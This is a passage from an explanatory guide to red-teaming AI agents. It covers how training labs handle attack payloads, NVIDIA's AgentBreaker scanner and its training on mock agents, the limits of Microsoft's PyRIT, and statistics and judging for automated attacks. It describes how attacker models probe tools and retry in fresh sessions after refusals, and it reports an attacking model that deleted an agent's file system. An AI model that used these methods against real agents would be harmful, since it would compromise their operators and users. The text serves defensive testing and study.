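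The remaining option is to withhold payloads, the exact text that makes an attack work. AI Goat largely publishes them, through example prompts in its labs and solutions to its challenges. This helps people who are learning alone and would otherwise get stuck. A more cautious project could publish the vulnerable agent, the condition for success and the fix, but give the payloads only to instructors and offer everyone else hints, as FinBot does.

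How much to withhold should depend on whether the attack works outside the classroom. An instruction that names the tools of an invented shop will need changes before it can harm a real one, so publishing it seems reasonable. Text that gets past a commercial guardrail unchanged is more dangerous, and there is a good case for withholding it until the vendor has had time to respond. Until then, however, the vendor's customers can't test their own agents against it.

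## Automated testing of agents: NVIDIA's AgentBreaker

A company with hundreds of agents can't have a person attack each one again whenever its model, prompt or tools change. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen of NVIDIA presented AgentBreaker, an open-source scanner in which one language model attacks an agent built on another. They argued that ordinary scanners test an agent's model but not its tools.

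### The four stages

AgentBreaker begins by mapping what the agent is for, which tools it has and what each tool can reach, mostly by querying the agent itself. SC Media (2026) reports that the scanner should query the agent several times, each time in a new session, because a model may withhold information if the questions look like an attack. The documentation of garak, NVIDIA's scanner for language models, describes an AgentBreaker module that can also load the tool list from a file. A company testing its own agent should use the file, since the agent's answers might omit a tool or include one that doesn't exist.

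Next, the attacking model looks for weaknesses in each tool. With the online shop's support agent, it might find that the lookup tool accepts any customer number. It then writes a message to exploit the weakness and sends it to the agent, and another model judges the reply. If the attack fails, the attacking model reads the whole exchange and tries something else. If it works, the scanner moves on to the next tool.

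The researchers had to correct several faults in this loop. The first agent they scanned could run commands, and the attacking model eventually deleted the agent's file system, which crashed the agent. They then limited the attacking model to harmless demonstrations, but a tester should still run the scanner only on an isolated copy of the agent. An agent that had refused once also tended to keep refusing, so the scanner now starts new sessions with the agent while the attacking model keeps what it has learned.

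Sometimes the attacking model refused to attack a tool, and the scanner skipped it. A scan report should list such tools as untested, or readers will assume they are safe.

### Two success rates

Lanyado and Cohen measure the scanner in two ways:

- The exploit success rate is the number of tools the scanner verifiably exploited divided by the number of vulnerable tools.
- The attack success rate is the number of attack messages that worked divided by the number sent.

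Suppose an agent has ten vulnerable tools. The scanner sends 43 messages and exploits six of the tools, each with one successful message. Its exploit success rate is 6/10, or 60%, and its attack success rate is 6/43, or 14%. Failed messages lower only the attack success rate, because the exploit success rate counts a tool as exploited however many attempts it took.

The results compare models as attackers:

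| Attacking model | Exploit success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open models before special training | About 40% to 53% | 6.3% to 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4% | 14% |
| NVIDIA's small open model after training | 66.1% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% | 16.1% |

The test used 30 agents and 50 scenarios at two levels of security, so few that the two-point gap between the trained model and Claude could come from a handful of tools. Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group, who attended the talk, writes in *Postcards From Las Vegas* (2026) that he can see companies starting to build teams around such methods. His comment is a sign of interest from outside NVIDIA, but he didn't repeat the experiment.

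A company can't calculate the exploit success rate for its own agent, because it doesn't know how many of the agent's tools are vulnerable. If a scan exploits three tools, it could have missed others. Even on the researchers' test agents, the trained model missed about a third of the vulnerable tools.

### Training on mock agents

Lanyado and Cohen needed thousands of complete attack records, from mapping the target to a successful attack, to train a small model as an attacker. They first attacked a few real agents and had a language model write variations on the results, but the variations were too similar to the originals.

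The researchers then wrote 500 profiles of agents for jobs such as IT support, human resources and finance, each with two to ten tools. They combined each profile with three reply styles and three security levels, which gave 4,500 mock agents. A language model simulated each agent and the results of its tool calls. The researchers kept the 1,000 agents that differed most from one another, and attacks on these produced about 5,000 training examples.

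The first round of training raised the small model's exploit success rate from 52.4% to 59.6%. The researchers then used more varied attacks, removed refusals and failed attempts from the training data, and reached 66.1%.

"Our attacker doesn't care if the agent is a real one or not," Cohen said at the talk. Training against simulated agents is reasonable for learning how to phrase a request or respond to a refusal. But a model simulating a file server may return an invented file where a real server would check the owner and refuse. The gain on the 30 test agents shows that the training helped, but SC Media doesn't say whether those agents had working tools. A better test of whether the skill carries over to real agents would be to run the attacker model, before and after training, against agents with working tools and permission checks, and count successes from the tool logs.

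#### What the cost figure compares

The claim that the small model is 75 to 125 times cheaper compares its cost per run, when hosted by the tester, with the price of using a leading company's model over the internet. An average scan cost about $0.007 with a small open model and $0.69 with a leading one. The presentation also put the trained scanner at 1.4 times the cost of the untrained small model, and the leading models at 75 to 125 times. If both figures are multiples of the untrained model's cost, the trained scanner is closer to 54 to 89 times cheaper than the leading models.

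Lanyado and Cohen estimate the saving for a large company, which one forecast expects to run more than 150,000 agents by 2028. Scanning them all once would cost about $100,000 with leading models and just over $1,000 with the small one. The comparison omits the cost of having people read the results. Reading them would take 2,500 hours at only one minute per agent, so the model would probably be a minor part of the total cost.

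A self-hosted model also keeps details of the agent inside the company and is less likely to refuse requests. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, guardrails on Anthropic's models blocked its work, so it switched to an open model.

### What PyRIT covers and misses

PyRIT is a free Microsoft toolkit for attacking language models automatically. It can send large sets of prompts, adapt an attack over many turns, disguise text by encoding or translating it, score the replies and log everything. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) rates it highly for this work but rates its support for testing tool misuse as only partial, because PyRIT can read what a model writes about using a tool but can't observe the tool call. It also can't track an agent's internal state or test several agents working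 together.

The evaluation's sample test plan sends a GPT model 20 requests to misuse tools, such as deleting an administrator's account. A second model then decides whether each reply is a refusal. This can be wrong in both directions:

| | The reply refuses | The reply agrees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no forbidden call | Correctly counted as a failed attack | Counted as a success, though nothing happened |
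| The agent makes the forbidden call | Counted as a failed attack, though the harm is done | Correctly counted as a success |

A developer can fix this by connecting PyRIT to simulated tools and scoring the calls they receive. That takes extra work, and the evaluation already describes PyRIT as hard for beginners. PyRIT still suits a company that wants to check after every update whether its model has become easier to persuade.

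AgentBreaker chooses attacks that fit the agent's tools, which improves on a fixed list of prompts. But the version in garak also checks for success through conversation with the agent, so it can miss some of what the tools did.

### Repeated attempts and clean results

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working each time, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that it fails once is 0.9, and the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

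1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The same formula helps explain AgentBreaker's two rates. If each message has a 14% chance of success, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed against about 60% of the tools (1 − 0.86⁶). This is close to Gemini's result, although the scanner may have made a different number of attempts.

Now suppose a tester makes 30 independent attempts and none works. The true success rate could still be well above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, the tester looks for the rate p at which 30 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

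(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

This is the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts (10%). Thirty attempts are too few to rule out an attack with a nearly two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, though the bound doesn't imply that the actual rate is probably near 10%.

| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
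| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The PyRIT test plan sets a target of less than 5% for a well-guarded model. Its results for tool misuse, which appear to be sample output, list no successes in 20 prompts. That is too few to show that a model meets the target, which would take at least 59 prompts with no successes.

#### When attempts are not independent

Both calculations can be badly wrong if attempts succeed or fail for the same underlying reason. Suppose one of ten tools has no ownership check, so every attack on it succeeds, while attacks on the other nine always fail. The average success rate is 10%, but ten attempts on one tool chosen at random still have only a 10% chance of success. The tester needs to try more tools, because repeated attempts on the same one don't improve that chance.

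If the model gives the same answer every time, sending one message 30 times also tests no more than sending it once. Automated attackers can develop a similar problem when their attacks become too alike. Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a model to talk an agent into prohibited tool use, and it succeeded on 67% of very hard tasks it hadn't seen in training. But its attacks mostly became short texts phrased like instructions. A thousand such attempts might be a poor test of how the agent handles an attacker who patiently builds a story.

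Attacks can become more dangerous when the attacker learns from failed attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacking model had 15 rounds to adapt. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% success rate would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, so the top result suggests that the attackers improved. The defending models had no memory of earlier rounds, so earlier attempts couldn't have weakened their resistance. The combined results of three attacking models included up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone, which supports AgentBreaker's use of several attackers.

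### Who decides that an attack worked

Ordinary code is the most reliable way to check for harm that leaves a definite trace, as in FinBot's detectors. A tester of the shop's agent could put an invented serial number in one customer's record and have a program search every outgoing email for it. The program would give the same result each time, but it would miss a leak if the agent summarised the record without the number.

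A model judge can recognise the summary, but it can also accept the wrong evidence of an exploit. In an early version of AgentBreaker, the attacking model wrote a harmless request to print a greeting. The agent printed it, and the judge recorded a successful exploit because the requested text had appeared. Lanyado and Cohen had to change the judge to look for a harmful effect, not just compliance.

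*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that surveys of the field recommend using several judges, which should reduce errors specific to one model. Adding judges won't help if they all see only the agent's reply and the evidence is in the tool log.

A person reading the full trace can tell whether a suspicious call served the user's request and whether the program carried it out. Costa and colleagues checked by hand every attack that appeared to succeed against their data-flow rules and found that none had. But nobody can read every trace from a scanner that runs all night, so people should check the cases that matter most.

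### Scanners and human testers

Automated testing is faster. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a test by the security company Dreadnode in which one operator set goals and an AI agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. The target was a mid-sized model from 2025, and the goals concerned harmful content and bias, so the test provides little evidence about tool abuse. As in the STAC experiments, the same model (here Kimi 2.5) was both attacker and judge.

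There is also some evidence that automated attacks work more often than manual ones. Dreadnode's paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), cites an analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 language model challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If the participants chose their own methods, though, the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate, which would explain part of the gap.

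Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the Dreadnode paper, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better than the paper's agent at long plans, deception that depends on context, and new kinds of attack. This is an expert's opinion, since nobody had formally compared the agent with human experts, but it deserves some weight because he had little reason to understate what his own system could do.

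Many people took part in the first Gray Swan contest, and only about 3% of their attacks broke a policy. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a benchmark built from the contest's data reached nearly 100% success against every agent tested. A program can therefore reuse the few attacks that worked.

Human testers are especially useful for finding problems in tool chains. AgentBreaker examines one tool at a time, but in the shop's leak neither the lookup nor the email was faulty alone. A person who knows the business would ask where a customer's record could end up. Newer programs are starting to search for unsafe combinations of tools. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes a method that maps how tools in different services depend on one another and picks a route across them before writing the attack. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) also covers accidents by generating situations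 in which an innocent or unclear request leads to unsafe tool calls. It also measures how much of the range of unsafe outcomes a set of tests covers, which a count of attacks can't show.

The shop could sensibly run a scanner on an isolated copy after each change and have a person design the tests that combine tools. That person would also read the trace of every reported success, because Help Net Security warns that a long list of critical findings can include errors by the scorer. To look for successful attacks that the judge missed, the person should also read a random sample of the reported failures. If a sample of 30 contains no missed success, up to about 10% of the reported failures could still be attacks that worked, by the same upper bound as before.
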